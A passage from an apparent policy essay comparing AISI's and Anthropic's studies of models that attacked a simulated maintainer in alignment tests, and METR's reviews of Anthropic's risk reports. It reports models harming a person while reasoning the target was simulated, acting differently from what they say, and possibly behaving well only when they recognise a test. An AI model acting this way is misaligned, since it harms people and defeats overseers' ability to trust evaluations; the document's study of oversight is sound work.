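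| Why newer models did better | Possibly because they recognised the test | Better alignment training may have contributed |
| Recommendation | Treat misbehaviour as evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation, and study how training causes it | A broader discussion of safe testing (in August) |

The two studies were not fully independent. The teams worked closely together and discussed their findings. AISI also used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to simulate the scenarios and classify the results. It ran the scenarios on its own version of Petri, a testing tool published on Anthropic's alignment research site. If Opus 5 tends to miss a certain kind of misconduct, AISI's figures will understate it, and Anthropic's own tests could easily miss it too.

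### What AISI's analysis added

Neither analysis came second in time, but if only Anthropic had published, we would still have most of the diagnosis of motivated reasoning. In September Anthropic had published an analysis of separate incidents in its own testing. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, that analysis had already found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated. AISI's confirmation of the pattern in a different incident is useful, but it isn't a new finding.

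AISI's comparison between companies contributed more. It showed that OpenAI's models sometimes behave the same way, so the cause is probably not specific to Anthropic's training. If Anthropic had published a table in which its newest models beat OpenAI's, readers would have had good reason to doubt it.

AISI also measured the gap between what models say and what they do. Six of the seven models tested this way often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap. This matters for anyone who judges a model's alignment by interviewing it.

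The two organisations differ most on why newer models attack less, which is also the question where Anthropic's commercial interest is strongest, since it sells those models. Remarks about possibly being in an alignment test appeared in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs, but far more often in those of the newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the decline in attacks to better alignment, because the models may have become better at recognising tests.

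Opus 5.5 has a clean record, and zero attacks in 300 independent runs would normally let us rule out an attack rate much above 1 percent. But a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would pass both AISI's simulations and Anthropic's. The two teams would then share an error, so their agreement would be worth little more than one team's result. A third team with another simulation wouldn't help much. Researchers would need a test that the model doesn't recognise, or records of what it does in ordinary use.

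Anthropic's analysis filled gaps in AISI's as well. It covered the other eight runs, and only Anthropic could look for the problem's cause in training. AISI's hypothesis about the cause is still untested, and testing it requires access to training.

AISI did not need any legal power for its part in this. Both companies had agreed to give it access to their models, and a nonprofit with the same access and enough computing power could have run the same comparison.

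### A nonprofit's second opinion

METR, the nonprofit that now has staff inside Anthropic, has already done this kind of independent checking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its reasons were that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and restrictions would probably limit the damage if the company were wrong.

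In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

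The reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its reasons, and the reasons matter for predicting whether future models will be safe. If today's models are safe because they are well aligned, a more capable model trained in the same way might be safe too, but if they are safe because they can't yet do enough harm, that reassurance will weaken as their abilities grow. Someone who read only Anthropic's report could easily have missed this distinction.

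Jurkovic and colleagues could not determine whether the models were misaligned, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access METR has since received. Even so, examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

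METR had much better access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a closely related question, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but this time readers could see much less of the evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, but nobody else can check whether it interpreted the evidence correctly. METR itself thought that much of the evidence had several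 plausible interpretations.

A government institute would probably have to keep the same trade secrets, but officials could see the evidence and act on it without publishing it.

A reviewer without legal powers can still have some effect. In May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to revise the public report as the update anticipated. METR also studies other companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside those companies.

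### What might still favour a state

METR's critics doubt that it is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would fail the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to accountants. The essay is a polemic, but METR has disclosed some of the facts in it. Some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also notes that METR has only about 35 employees.

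METR's reviews are evidence against the harsher parts of this criticism, since a reviewer eager to please Anthropic is unlikely to have called the company's report far from adequate. But METR also endorsed the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic, so the reviews can't prove that METR is independent.

Public funding would remove one source of doubt. Taxpayers fund AISI, whereas METR (2025) appealed for donations to support all its main lines of work. According to Gyges, METR has received $10 million through a programme paid for by a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. It is hard to say whether such a distant connection would influence anyone. A government institute could avoid such funding ties, although some of its researchers will want jobs at AI companies later.

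A government institute such as AISI also has a duty to report to ministers, who can ask it about a particular model or risk and expect an answer. METR, by contrast, can choose what to study and can drop a question that threatens its access. The duty is valuable only if AISI's staff feel free to deliver bad news and somebody in government wants to hear it.

A state's strongest advantage is probably that it can act on a result. In the arithmetic above, a second test was useful mainly because it might fail and change somebody's decision. If METR found that a model was unsafe, it could tell the developer and publish as much as its agreement allowed. The European Commission could restrict the model's sale, and British ministers could ask Parliament for a similar power.

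However, a state can act on a study it didn't carry out. A regulator could require a second assessment, choose an assessor such as METR, and act on the result, much as financial regulators use the work of private auditors.

Governments also have an interest in how these studies turn out. A harsh finding about a leading developer could discourage the investment that British ministers want. The American government wants its companies to stay ahead of China's and its national security agencies to use the most advanced models. A defence ministry that relies on a model has reason to hope the model is safe. It may also want a model that carries out military orders without objecting, even though other people would consider that model dangerous.

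A government's second opinion loses much of its value where these interests match the developer's. Even without lying, its testers might be slower to pursue an awkward result or might give a model the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. If that led them to pass 80 percent of the unsafe models that the developer had already passed, their approval would raise our confidence from 79 percent to 81 percent, the same small gain as when two teams share faulty software.

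AISI's own conduct was also at issue in the July incident, because it had designed the test. An investigation by AISI's staff cannot be fully independent on that point, however careful they are. AISI is giving METR, a nonprofit, the transcripts and other access so that it can separately review the state's work.
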